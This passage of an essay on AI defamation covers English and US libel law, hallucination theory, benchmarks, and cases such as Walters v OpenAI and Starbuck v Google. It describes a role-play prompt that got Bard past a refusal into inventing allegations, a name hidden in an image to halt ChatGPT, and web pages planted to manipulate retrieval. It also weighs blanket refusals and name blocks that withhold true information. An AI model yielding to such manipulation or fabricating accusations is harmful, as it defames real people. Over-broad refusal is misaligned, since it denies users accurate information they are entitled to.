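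In *The Defamation Machine*, Grimmelmann asks whether an AI can have knowledge, and points out that lawyers need not accept philosophers' answers, since the law has always used artificial rules for artificial persons such as corporations. Even if a judge accepted that a model believed its output, this would not help the operator much. A newspaper can rely on its journalists' beliefs because they are people acting for it, but Enyo Law reports that no English authority decides whether an AI can make a statement on behalf of a legal person. A model's belief in a criminal conviction it had just invented would also hardly be reasonable.

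Operators have a more promising argument based on what their staff believed about the system as a whole. The people who built a chatbot may reasonably have thought that it was usually accurate and that answering questions about public figures served the public interest. The final UKJT statement offers an analogy from the law of deceit, which requires knowledge that a statement is false or recklessness about whether it is true. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that meeting this requirement does not necessarily depend on anyone reviewing each output, provided that people were sufficiently involved in the parameters, objectives or deployment of the AI communication. Similar involvement could perhaps also show that a company published responsibly.

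The wording of section 4 is against this argument, because it requires a belief about publishing "the statement complained of", and a belief that most answers are useful has little to do with an unforeseen accusation against one person. A narrower belief might be enough. Suppose an editor sets up a model to summarise investigations of ministers by three newspapers she trusts, compares several hundred summaries with the articles, and concludes that publishing such summaries is in the public interest. She has at least considered the kind of statement that appears in the bribery example. Wills notes that English courts judge honesty under this defence by the meaning the defendant intended. The editor intended the summaries to mean what the articles meant, whereas nobody at a general chatbot company intended to say anything about the accountant.

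Evidence of testing would support such a belief only if the testing covered defamation. Wills cautions that the AI industry's published safety practices mainly address other risks. For example, testing whether a model would help someone build a weapon does not show a company how often the model makes up criminal convictions.

American litigation also shows why companies may be reluctant to rely on a general belief about their system's outputs. In *Walters*, according to the think tank AEI, the judge held that the possibility of mistakes by ChatGPT did not show that OpenAI knew the particular output was probably false. A company that relied in Georgia on its ignorance of a specific output would look inconsistent if it asked a London court to accept a general belief about all outputs.

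### Offering to make amends

A company that wants to settle is in a better position if it did not know about the output. Under sections 2 to 4 of the Defamation Act 1996, a defendant can make a written offer, before serving its defence, to publish a suitable correction and apology and to pay compensation and costs. If the claimant accepts, the claim ends, and a judge sets the compensation if the parties cannot agree. Judges reduce the amount to reward a prompt apology. The Court of Appeal upheld a reduction of half in *Nail v News Group Newspapers* (2004), so a libel worth £40,000 in damages might cost £20,000 plus legal costs.

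If the claimant refuses an offer of amends, the offer becomes a defence unless the claimant proves that the defendant knew, or had reason to believe, that the statement referred to the claimant and was both false and defamatory. In *Milne v Express Newspapers* (2004), the Court of Appeal held that this test requires something close to malice, so carelessness is not enough. An operator that first learned of the invented conviction from the accountant's complaint could therefore offer amends with some confidence, but its position would be weaker if the same false claim reappeared a month later.

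A newspaper can print its correction where the error appeared. An operator could write to the users who received the false answer, if it still has the logs. It could also display a correction whenever someone searches for the accountant's name, but that might expose many people to an accusation they had never heard.

The procedure makes strict liability less harsh, but it does not help a publisher that wants to defend a true statement. In the bribery example, the operator would have to apologise for an accurate answer and pay the person who took the bribes. A defendant that relies on a refused offer also gives up every other defence.

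### Are AI companies worse off than newspapers?

Suppose a newspaper and a chatbot publish the same true allegation that a minister took bribes, and neither can prove it. The newspaper's reporters spoke to three insiders, saw part of a bank statement and asked the minister for comment, so the newspaper has a good defence under section 4. The chatbot's operator would probably lose because nobody there considered the allegation. In this sense the law does treat AI companies more harshly, because it presumes the allegation is false without giving them the defence that makes this presumption easier to justify for the press.

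However, the newspaper wins because it checked the story. If it had printed the allegation from an anonymous email without making any inquiries, it would probably lose too. A company that checked nothing does not deserve a defence based on checking, though it can still offer amends on the same terms as a newspaper.

This reply is weaker against a company that took care over its whole system. Suppose one operator limits answers about crime to court records and established newspapers and tests them on thousands of names, while a competitor does neither. If both products generate the same false statement, the section 4 defence probably fails for both, because nobody at either company considered the statement. The careful operator should face fewer claims, but it has no better defence to those it faces.

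Operators can also reasonably complain about how the law treats accurate summaries of good journalism. Section 6 of the 2013 Act protects peer-reviewed statements in scientific and academic journals, and fair and accurate summaries of them, so an AI overview that correctly summarised a journal article about a scientist's fabricated data could be privileged. Parliament made no similar rule for summaries of newspaper articles that section 4 protects. An operator whose overview correctly summarised the investigation of the minister would have to establish its own reasonable belief, even though the newspaper had done the checking.

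## What a developer can check before and after publication

Before a newspaper prints that a minister took bribes, a reporter asks each source how they know, compares their accounts with documents, and puts the allegation to the minister. A lawyer then reads the article and may insist on changes. These checks can take weeks, and they all apply to a specific text before anyone outside the newspaper has read it. A chatbot generates its answer within seconds, and the user often starts reading before the answer is finished.

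Software can imitate some of these steps by searching for documents and using a second model to check an answer for accusations, somewhat as a lawyer would. Asking the subject for comment is much harder to automate. If an operator contacted the accountant whenever a user asked about her, it would reveal that user's private questions, and making the user wait for her reply would be impractical.

A company can, however, test its whole system before release by asking the model about thousands of people and counting the false accusations. If one answer in 10,000 contained a false accusation, the company would need about 30,000 test answers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. At that rate, if the product gave a million answers about named people each day, about 100 of them would contain a false accusation. The company could use the tests to estimate roughly how often this happens,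 but not to predict that the accountant would be one of the victims.

### Why models make mistakes about little-known people

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical explanation for models' false statements. It considers arbitrary facts such as birthdays, where knowing a thousand does not help anyone work out the next. Its main result concerns base models, which have completed only the first stage of training, on a large body of text.

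The argument uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20 per cent of the examples in a large sample concern facts that occur only once in it, then about 20 per cent of further examples will probably concern facts that the sample does not contain. A base model imitates its training text, which usually gives an answer, so it tends to produce a date even for people whose dates are missing from that text, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

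Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the share of them whose fact appears exactly once, and *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. If *s* = 0.20, *E* = 364 and *N* = 100 million, the second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015. If δ is also zero, the model must give wrong answers at least 18 per cent of the time. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 0.90, so the formula gives no useful minimum.

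The last term, δ, explains how a model can avoid errors by declining to answer some questions. It is the difference between how often the model produces the responses it rates as likely and how often those responses occur in the training text. Ordinary training pushes this difference towards zero. But suppose the training text always gives a date, and a model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly and responds "I don't know" to the rest. Its likely responses make up everything it produces but only 80 per cent of the training text, which never contains "I don't know". This makes δ 0.20, which cancels out *s*, so the formula no longer requires any errors.

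*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives an earlier version of the theorem that does not allow for prompts or for the answer "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of that earlier bound guarantees nothing once the training text is large enough compared with the number of unseen facts.

Companies could use the later stages of training to teach their models to decline more often. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for declining. They suggest telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90 per cent confident, and deducting nine points for a mistake. A guess with an 80 per cent chance of being right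 would then lose one point on average. For accusations of crime, a developer could require 99 per cent confidence and deduct 99 points for a mistake.

Everyone has a birthday, but most people have no criminal record, so a model could avoid most errors about convictions by always answering that it knows of none. The theorem therefore explains why a model is likely to get details about an obscure accountant wrong, but it does not predict how often the model will falsely say she has a conviction.

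Whether a model generates a false accusation depends partly on the question. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, explain that when a user asks a base model what somebody was accused of, the most likely continuation is an accusation. ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 generated a false statement that Lemley, a law professor, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets, a subject he writes about. The newer GPT-4 did not generate that statement.

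### What the tests count

In April 2025, OpenAI published results from PersonQA, which the *o3 and o4-mini system card* describes as a set of questions and publicly available facts about people. Willison (2025) reprinted the results for three OpenAI models but could not find further details of the test.

| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
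| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

The last column is the remainder after subtracting the two published figures from 100%, assuming both are shares of all the questions. On that assumption, o3 gave more correct answers than the older o1 but also more false ones, largely because it declined less often. OpenAI's description does not distinguish a wrong birthplace from a false claim of a criminal conviction, so the results do not show how many errors would have damaged someone's reputation.

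These models are now old, and newer results are hard to compare with theirs. OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the new model a score of 4.2 per cent on an "internal hallucination benchmark", against 12.2 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark probably did not test facts about people, because the post elsewhere describes Astra as three times less likely to make inaccurate claims about its own capabilities, which is roughly the ratio between the two scores.

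Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI had changed the score to 2 per cent on launch day and later changed it back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told her that the company had not disclosed the number of test items.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a different test, based on real conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. It counts how many answers contain any error and how many repeat the error the user reported. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. OpenAI warns that these cases are unusually prone to errors, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. It also does not separate questions about people from other questions. Still, someone who has complained about a libel would want a measure much like the count of repeated errors.

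Error rates also depend on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* reports that about 0.8 per cent of an earlier OpenAI model's claims were incorrect, while 5.8 per cent of its responses contained at least one major error. If each claim in a ten-claim biography independently has a 0.8 per cent chance of being wrong, the biography has nearly an 8 per cent chance of containing a mistake.

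Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, on general facts. According to hugobowne's *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the model answered 12.1 per cent of a difficult multilingual question set incorrectly and responded that it was unsure to 55.2 per cent. Another test used questions with false premises, such as "When did the accountant leave prison?" would be if the accountant had never been there. The model scored 80 per cent for honesty on this test, so a leading question may still produce a false story fairly often.

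None of these 2026 results gives the rate of false accusations against private individuals. A developer could measure it by choosing people whom few texts mention, asking the model both neutral and leading questions about them, and publishing the share of answers that contain a false and damaging claim.

### Summaries, searches and refusals

An operator can use software to compare each sentence of an AI overview with the pages it summarises, and remove any sentence those pages do not support. The Munich court that ruled against Google found that checking against the sources was possible. Henderson and colleagues report that such comparisons can reduce hallucinations, although repeated checks and revisions make answers slower and more expensive. Without reliable checking, links can make an answer look more accurate than it is. A 2023 study cited by Henderson and colleagues found that links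 fully supported only 51.5 per cent of the sentences that AI search engines generated.

This check works best when the model has added something to its sources. It would not help the man accused of harassment, because an accurate summary of the forum post would pass. English law would still require the operator to prove that the harassment happened.

A stricter version allows the software only to quote, so it cannot invent a conviction, but it can still quote misleadingly. Henderson and colleagues found a case in which Google answered a question about what to do during a seizure by quoting a website's list of things not to do. An accurate quotation about a defendant could similarly mislead readers if it appeared under a witness's name.

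Searching before answering helps most when reliable pages about the person exist. The accountant is harder to protect because few websites report that a person has never been to prison. If the search finds nothing, the model may still guess, and Kalai and colleagues note that the usual tests reward guessing. Searching also exposes the model to pages written to manipulate it. A rival could publish false claims about the accountant in the hope that chatbots would repeat them.

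The operator could instead have the model decline to discuss accusations against private individuals. This would protect the accountant, but it would also deny accurate information to a family checking whether a builder had defrauded earlier customers. The software would also have to tell who is private, which is difficult when a dentist and a senator share a name.

A model that declines to answer more often can make far fewer errors while giving only slightly fewer correct answers. Republic World (2025) describes OpenAI's comparison of two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 75 per cent of the questions wrongly. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly, slightly fewer than o4-mini, but made far fewer errors because it declined more often.

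Users can get round refusals, sometimes by accident. Google's Bard chatbot declined to say what Peter Henderson had been accused of, but when the question began with "Be a great private investigator", it produced detailed, false allegations of academic misconduct. Asking a model how sure it is also offers little protection. Henderson and colleagues cite a study in which models were less accurate when researchers asked them to answer with 100 per cent certainty than with almost any other level of certainty.

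### Blocking a name

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped working when they mentioned certain people, including Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley, whom it had defamed, as well as the Harvard professor Jonathan Zittrain and the television presenter David Faber. 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* found that typing one of the blocked names anywhere in a prompt produced an error message and ended the chat.

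Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced these halts to a hard-coded filter, a fixed rule that stops the output before it reaches the user. Hood's name was probably the first it blocked. In April 2023, OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements about him within his 28-day deadline. Ars Technica treats this as the end of the dispute, although Hood apparently did not drop it until February 2024.

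OpenAI did not explain most of the blocks. A spokesperson told the New York Times, in an article that Deccan Herald republished as *Why wouldn't ChatGPT say this dead professor's name?*, that ChatGPT might withhold information about people to protect their privacy. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* suggests that OpenAI wanted to avoid nuisance legal threats. That is plausible for Hood, but Zittrain had not asked for a block, and ChatGPT would still discuss Mark Walters, who had sued.

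A name block takes little effort to add and prevents nearly every false statement about the person within the product, however the model words it, but it also prevents true ones. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) complained that people had been unable to use the chatbot to research him for more than a year. He had not sued, and he said OpenAI had never contacted him about the false claims.

The block on "David Mayer" shows how blocking a name can affect people who share it. OpenAI removed the block, saying that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Until then, a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Ars Technica also reports that Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, ended a chat by hiding the name in faint lettering in an image. Anyone could have put a blocked name on a web page to stop ChatGPT from summarising the page.

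The filter did not apply to OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models. Another company's product could therefore still have produced the same libel about a person whose name ChatGPT blocked.

### Filtering accusations and changing the model

A more selective filter would use a second model to find answers that accuse a named person of wrongdoing. Operators already use similar software to detect hate speech and other harmful text. But the wording of an accusation doesn't show whether it is true, so the filter also has to check the facts. Henderson and colleagues found that research on automated fact-checking had produced mixed results by 2023. Better search and better models should have improved fact-checking since then, but it still can't settle a claim when no evidence exists.

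Even a fairly accurate filter would block many true statements. Suppose that 10,000 of the million daily answers about named people contain an accusation, and 100 of these accusations are false. A filter that blocks 90 per cent of the false accusations and 5 per cent of the true ones would block 90 false accusations and 495 true ones, so about 85 per cent of the blocked accusations would be true. An operator that feared lawsuits might accept this, since it would probably face more trouble over the 10 false accusations it missed than over the 495 true ones it removed.

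Developers can also train the model further on examples written or rated by people, which can teach it to refuse questions or answer them more accurately. Henderson and colleagues report that this training can make the model's probabilities a worse guide to whether its answers are correct. They also warn that a company could avoid libels by training its model to be positive about everyone, which would hide real misconduct. In the bribery example, such a model would praise a minister who takes bribes.

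In model editing, engineers try to find the parameters that most affect an output about a particular subject and change only those. The new answer may not appear when a user phrases the question differently, and the edit may affect answers about other people, so engineers have to test rephrased questions and questions about other people as well as the sentence in the complaint.

Retraining a large model from scratch costs far more, and it may not solve the problem. If the model learned a false accusation from a web page, the developer can remove that page from the training text before retraining. But no page contained the accountant's invented conviction, and the developer could hardly remove every report of a fraud trial.

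### Making a correction last

When a newspaper corrects an online article, everyone who opens it afterwards sees the new version. A chatbot's operator has no stored article to correct, because the model generates a new answer for each user. Unless the operator blocks the name or the whole subject, it can usually only make the false statement less likely.

In the earlier example of 2,000 questions a year, a correction that cut the share of false answers from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent would reduce their number from 100 a year to two. The accountant would be much better off, but a newspaper that repeated a libel twice after correcting it would look careless.

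The operator also cannot easily confirm that a correction has worked. If it asks the question 300 times and never gets the false answer, the rate of false answers is probably below 1 per cent. That could still mean up to 20 false answers a year. More tests would give a better estimate but could not cover every way a user might ask about her.

A false statement may return when the operator replaces the model. A careful company would keep a list of the false statements people had complained about and test whether each new version repeats them. This costs little compared with training a model, and a company that failed to do it would have trouble explaining why the same libel reappeared.

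### Gemma and the limits of withdrawal

Google releases the parameters of its Gemma models for anyone to download. In 2025 it also let people try Gemma on AI Studio, a website for software developers. Blackburn (2025), a US senator from Tennessee, wrote to Google on 30 October that someone had asked Gemma whether she had ever been accused of rape. The model invented an accusation by a state trooper during a 1987 election campaign and added links to news articles. No such accusation existed, the campaign took place in 1998, and the links led to error pages or unrelated stories. Blackburn told Google to shut the model down until the company could control it.

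Google removed Gemma from AI Studio. According to Outlook Business' *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio*, the company said non-developers had been asking the model factual questions, a use Google had not intended. Developers could still use Gemma through an API.

In a second letter, almost three weeks later, Blackburn (2025) objected that the removal did not affect copies that developers had already downloaded and built into their own products. This is correct. Google can publish an improved version, but it cannot make people switch to it, and it cannot add a name block to software on their computers. It therefore has to do most of its checking before release, when it does not yet know who will run the model or what they will ask.

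Blackburn also disputed Google's position, as she described it, that such hallucinations are unavoidable in language models. She reported that Gemini, Google's main chatbot, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question. One good answer is weak evidence, since another attempt might have gone differently. But the work of Kalai and colleagues supports her main point, because a model can decline to answer instead of inventing an accusation. Google could have trained Gemma to decline more often before releasing it, though anyone who downloaded the model could have trained it to answer again.

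The businesses that run Gemma can still add their own searches, filters and name blocks. If their copies generated text accusing the accountant of fraud, she would have to find each business and complain to it separately.

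## American law, where the claimant must prove falsity and fault

American states inherited the English law of libel, and for most of their history they kept the two rules that favour English claimants. Courts presumed that a defamatory statement was false, and a publisher could be liable even if it had taken care. The US Supreme Court replaced both rules for most statements on matters of public concern, because they conflicted with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. The Court changed the rule on fault in 1964 and settled the burden of proving falsity in 1986.

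### From Sullivan to Hepps

*New York Times v Sullivan* (1964) began with an advertisement by civil rights campaigners about police conduct in Montgomery, Alabama. It got several details wrong, saying for example that the authorities had arrested Martin Luther King seven times when they had arrested him four times. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, sued the newspaper although the advertisement did not name him, and an Alabama jury awarded him $500,000. Under Alabama law, the newspaper's main defence was to prove the advertisement true in every detail.

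The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. Justice Brennan reasoned that people who argue about public affairs inevitably make mistakes, and that a defence of truth does not protect them well enough. They may keep quiet about something true because they doubt they can prove it in court, or cannot afford to try. A public official must therefore prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court extended this rule to public figures in 1967. A year later it explained that recklessness requires serious doubts about the truth, so a failure to check is not enough.

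The newspaper's own files contained reports that contradicted the advertisement. The Court held that this did not amount to knowledge, because the people responsible for publishing the advertisement had not looked at them. An AI company could similarly argue that having accurate reports about a person in its training text does not show that anyone at the company knew a particular output was false.

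*Gertz v Robert Welch* (1974) concerned people who are neither officials nor public figures. A magazine linked to the far-right John Birch Society had called Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, a communist and implied he had a criminal record. The Court thought private individuals deserve more protection because they have not sought attention and cannot easily answer back in the press. States may let them win without proof of actual malice, but may not impose liability without fault, so in practice a private claimant must prove at least negligence. A claimant who proves only negligence can recover for actual injury, but cannot recover presumed or punitive damages.

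After *Gertz*, a state could still presume that the statement was false as long as it required the claimant to prove fault. Pennsylvania did so until *Philadelphia Newspapers v Hepps* (1986). The *Philadelphia Inquirer* had reported that Maurice Hepps, whose company franchised a chain of shops, had links to organised crime and used them to influence the state government. The trial judge thought the presumption unconstitutional and told the jury that Hepps had to prove the articles false. The jury found for the newspaper. Pennsylvania's highest court ordered a new trial in which the newspaper would have to prove them true, but the US Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four.

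Justice O'Connor, for the majority, accepted that either rule will produce some wrong results when the evidence leaves the truth uncertain. Making claimants prove falsity would protect "some speech that is false, but unprovably so". She preferred that mistake to holding publishers liable for true statements they cannot prove, because publishers who fear having to prove everything will hold back true statements on matters of public concern. She also thought the extra burden on claimants would be small, because they must prove fault anyway and much of the evidence that a newspaper was careless also tends to show that its story was wrong.

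Justice Stevens replied for the dissenters that the fault requirement already protected careful publishers, who would win regardless of who had to prove truth or falsity. The majority's rule therefore helped only publishers whom a jury found careless or dishonest. He worried that a malicious accuser could choose an allegation that the victim could not disprove because records had gone missing or witnesses had died. Claims of guilt by association, like those about Hepps, are particularly hard to disprove.

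O'Connor's point about overlapping evidence is weaker for language models. If a reporter ignored a witness who contradicted the story, that shows carelessness and suggests that the story is false. Proof that an AI company skipped a safety test may show carelessness, but it isn't evidence of whether a particular man harassed his colleague, so he would have to prove falsity and fault largely separately.

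The rules depend on who is suing and on what subject:

| Claimant and subject | Who must prove truth or falsity | Fault the claimant must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Public official or public figure, public concern | Claimant proves falsity | Actual malice |
| Private individual, public concern | Claimant proves falsity, at least against the media | At least negligence |
| Private individual, private concern | State law decides | State law decides, usually negligence |

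In *Hepps*, the Supreme Court left open whether the rule on falsity also covers defendants outside the media, and it has still not decided the point. Many lower courts have since given other speakers the same First Amendment protection as the press, so an AI company would probably benefit from *Hepps* too.

In *Dun & Bradstreet v Greenmoss Builders* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld an award of $50,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages without proof of actual malice, because the false statement was on a matter of private concern. A credit agency had told five subscribers that a building contractor had filed for bankruptcy. In fact a former employee of the contractor had filed, and a teenager working for the agency had attached the filing to the wrong name. A chatbot that makes the same mistake when answering a lender's private question seems closer to this agency's position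 than to that of the *New York Times*.

In the disputed accusation case, who wins on the issue of truth could depend on whether the court treats harassment at work as a matter of public concern. If it does, the man must prove that the harassment did not happen, and he fails. If the court regards it as a private matter between two colleagues, a state may still make the operator prove the accusation. There is no such doubt in the bribery example, where the powerful person must prove falsity and cannot, because the allegation is true.

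### Section 230 and a model's own words

American law also protects intermediaries more strongly than English law does. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a court may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. In *Zeran v America Online* (1997), an anonymous user had posted advertisements for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing, with Kenneth Zeran's telephone number on them. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred Zeran from suing AOL for being slow to remove the advertisements after he complained. Two years later, Demon Internet lost its defence in an English case with similar circumstances.

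The protection covers only information from another "information content provider", which the Act defines as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. If a chatbot invents the accountant's conviction, no other provider supplied that information. In *Can AI Libel You?*, law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer conclude that Section 230 offers no protection for AI-generated content. In *Bouck* (2026), a court accepted that generative AI tools can make a platform a creator of content, according to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026). Google did not argue that Section 230 was a ground for dismissing the *Starbuck* case.

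The protection is more plausible for an overview that only reproduces what a website contains. *Large Libel Models Strike Again?*, a Reason piece on a Utah man's suit against Google (*Murray v Alphabet*), distinguishes claims over inaccurate source material from claims that the model composed the allegation itself. Murray makes the second kind of claim, since he says the sex crime allegations appeared only in the AI overview. If the overview in the disputed accusation case copied the forum post word for word, an American court might well dismiss the man's claim before considering whether the accusation was true. Under the English repetition rule, the operator would have to prove that the harassment happened. If the model paraphrased the post, an American court would have to decide whether the new wording contributed to what makes the statement defamatory.

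### Walters v OpenAI

Judge Tracie Cason decided the claim against OpenAI in Gwinnett County, Georgia, on 19 May 2025. Frederick Riehl, the journalist who received the output, was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had brought against Washington state's attorney general. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) recounts that Riehl first pasted parts of the foundation's complaint into ChatGPT and received an accurate summary. He then supplied only a link. ChatGPT responded that it could not open links, but after several more attempts it generated a summary anyway. That summary described an embezzlement lawsuit and named Mark Walters as the foundation's treasurer and the man accused.

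Riehl already had the real complaint and a press release about it, and he established within an hour and a half that the story was false. Goldman notes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl also sat on the foundation's board.

OpenAI first asked the court to dismiss the claim without considering evidence. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT was "a private drafting tool" whose users own its output and are responsible for it, so giving a user an answer was not publication. The court refused to dismiss the claim in January 2024. After both sides had gathered evidence, Cason ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds.

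On meaning, she held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact. ChatGPT had responded that it could not read the document, and the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. OpenAI's terms and the product itself warned of errors, and Riehl knew from experience that the chatbot sometimes made things up. This reasoning depends heavily on Riehl's circumstances. An employer who asked about a job applicant would have no court complaint to compare with the answer, and might never have seen the chatbot get anything wrong. Goldman points out that this kind of lawsuit would be pointless if disclaimers alone were enough to defeat a claim.

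The second ground was lack of fault. In Georgia libel law, a publisher is negligent if it takes less care than a reasonable publisher with the usual skill and experience of its profession. Walters offered no evidence of what that standard was for an AI company or how OpenAI had failed to meet it. OpenAI's expert, Dr White, testified that the company led the industry in reducing false output, and Walters called no one to contradict this. He argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would produce false statements. Cason answered that this would be strict liability, since a developer would be liable for every mistake "no matter the care it took".

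Cason also found that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights, and so had to prove actual malice. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) had described him as nationally known, and he accepted that each quarter-hour of his radio programme drew an audience of 1.2 million. The court reasoned that he could use the programme to correct false statements. Broadcasting a correction works poorly against a chatbot, because Walters could not know which users had received such a story, and most of them may never listen to his programme. He would have lost on fault even as a private figure, because he failed to prove negligence.

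The third ground was damages. Walters admitted under oath that the output had not harmed him and that he was not seeking compensation for actual loss. He could not get punitive damages because Georgia law requires a claimant to request a correction first, and he had never asked OpenAI for one. He argued that the court should presume damage because the output accused him of a crime, but his admission rebutted the presumption.

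The judgment only weakly supports the idea that AI companies are generally careful enough. A claimant who called an expert and had lost a job would present a much harder case. Goldman also sees a problem in judging OpenAI by industry practice, because the largest company mostly sets that practice and will nearly always meet it, while smaller ones may not. If every company in an industry neglected a cheap precaution, a standard based on custom would excuse them all.

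### Starbuck v Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker who lives in Tennessee, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. In *Complaint*, Starbuck (2025) alleged that Google's AI products had spread lies about him for nearly two years. Google asked the court to dismiss the claim, and Judge Adams refused on 24 July 2026. She had to assume that the facts Starbuck alleged were true, so her ruling does not establish any of them.

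The claim rests on 22 outputs from between 14 August and 17 October 2025, which Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists individually. Starbuck says that all of them are fabrications, and Google did not contend that any was true. They fall into these groups:

| Content of the outputs | Number | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual assault, rape, sexual abuse or misconduct, in some outputs against a minor | 9 | 14 August to 9 October |
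| Stalking, harassment, abuse or neglect, with accusers including a nanny and an ex-wife who does not exist | 4 | 14 to 19 August |
| A criminal record, including convictions for assault and for breaching a restraining order, a guilty plea after a shooting, and a resulting risk to children | 4 | 19 August to 17 October |
| Involvement in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 | 4 | 15 to 27 August |
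| A false claim to have served in the military | 1 | 14 August |

Starbuck had complained long before the 22 outputs appeared. In December 2023 he wrote on X that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was linking him to a white supremacist, tagging the company and its chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day. He posted again on 22 February 2024, and two days later the employee wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Google's legal department then received letters from him dated 31 July and 12 August 2025. The first output came two days after the second letter. Bard's statements are not part of the claim, but Starbuck uses them as evidence that Google knew it had a problem.

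He also alleges that 2,843,917 different users received false statements about him, a figure Google's own AI gave in answer to a question. Google objected that Starbuck could not call its model unreliable about him and then rely on it for this number. Adams replied that it was at least possible that the system tracked its users and had counted correctly. In Delaware, a claim survives a motion to dismiss if success is conceivable, a lower bar than the plausibility federal courts require.

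The number is almost worthless as evidence. A language model can invent a precise figure as easily as it can invent a criminal conviction, and it normally has no access to records of what other users have seen. Unless Google had connected the model to such records, the figure was probably another hallucination. The same applies to Starbuck's allegation that the AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google's logs and its employees' testimony could settle both points later in the case.

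As further evidence of publication, Starbuck said that his children and colleagues had received false statements, and that two people had approached him in 2025, one asking about assault allegations and the other apparently believing he had taken part in the riot. Google told the court that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to produce the outputs and could not "name a single person who was actually misled" (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*). Adams held that Starbuck did not have to name the recipients yet, though Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged that the two people would eventually have to give evidence.

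Google relied on *Walters* to argue that no reasonable reader would believe its outputs. Judge Adams distinguished the case mainly because Judge Cason had ruled after both sides had collected evidence. The Delaware court had not seen Google's disclaimers and could not tell which users had seen them. Delaware law also does not require proof that a recipient believed the statement. On actual malice, Walters had argued only that OpenAI knew its product could make mistakes, whereas Starbuck alleged that Google had designed its system to harm him and had ignored specific complaints.

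The complaints are the stronger of those two allegations. Adams noted that a company acts with actual malice only if the people responsible for the publication acted with it. This requirement, which dates from the unread files in *Sullivan*, is difficult to apply when no particular person is responsible for an output. Google argued that letters to its lawyers did not prove what its engineers knew. Adams was not convinced that the legal department played no part in policing outputs, and observed that managing an AI product is a team effort. She had not seen the letters, so she assumed in Starbuck's favour that they might have identified the same false statements.

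Google assumed for its motion that an AI output can be defamatory, and Adams expressly took no position on whether such claims are viable. She also did not rule on the effect of disclaimers or on who at Google was responsible. She did not choose between Delaware and Tennessee law, and the claim survived under either. Tennessee does not presume damage, but Starbuck's account of his fear of attack was enough to allege emotional distress.

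### Keene and the other claims

The television series *Black Bird* tells the story of James Keene, who befriended a suspected serial killer in prison to obtain evidence for the FBI. Keene alleges in his complaint that in May 2025 Google's AI overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women, and cited Wikipedia for the sentence, though its article did not mention one. The model seems to have attributed the suspect's history to Keene, much as Copilot attributed to the reporter Martin Bernklau crimes he had covered.

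Keene's case is in the federal court in Chicago. Mealey's *Google* (2026) describes Google's argument that, given the disclaimers, ordinary users would not believe the overviews conveyed facts. In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let the defamation claim over the overviews continue because the parties disagreed about whether a disclaimer had appeared. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Keene counts as a limited public figure and must prove actual malice. Keene states in a later filing that the court dismissed one exhibit on Google's motion, and the filing omits the allegations tied to that exhibit. A statement from 27 June 2025 remains in the case.

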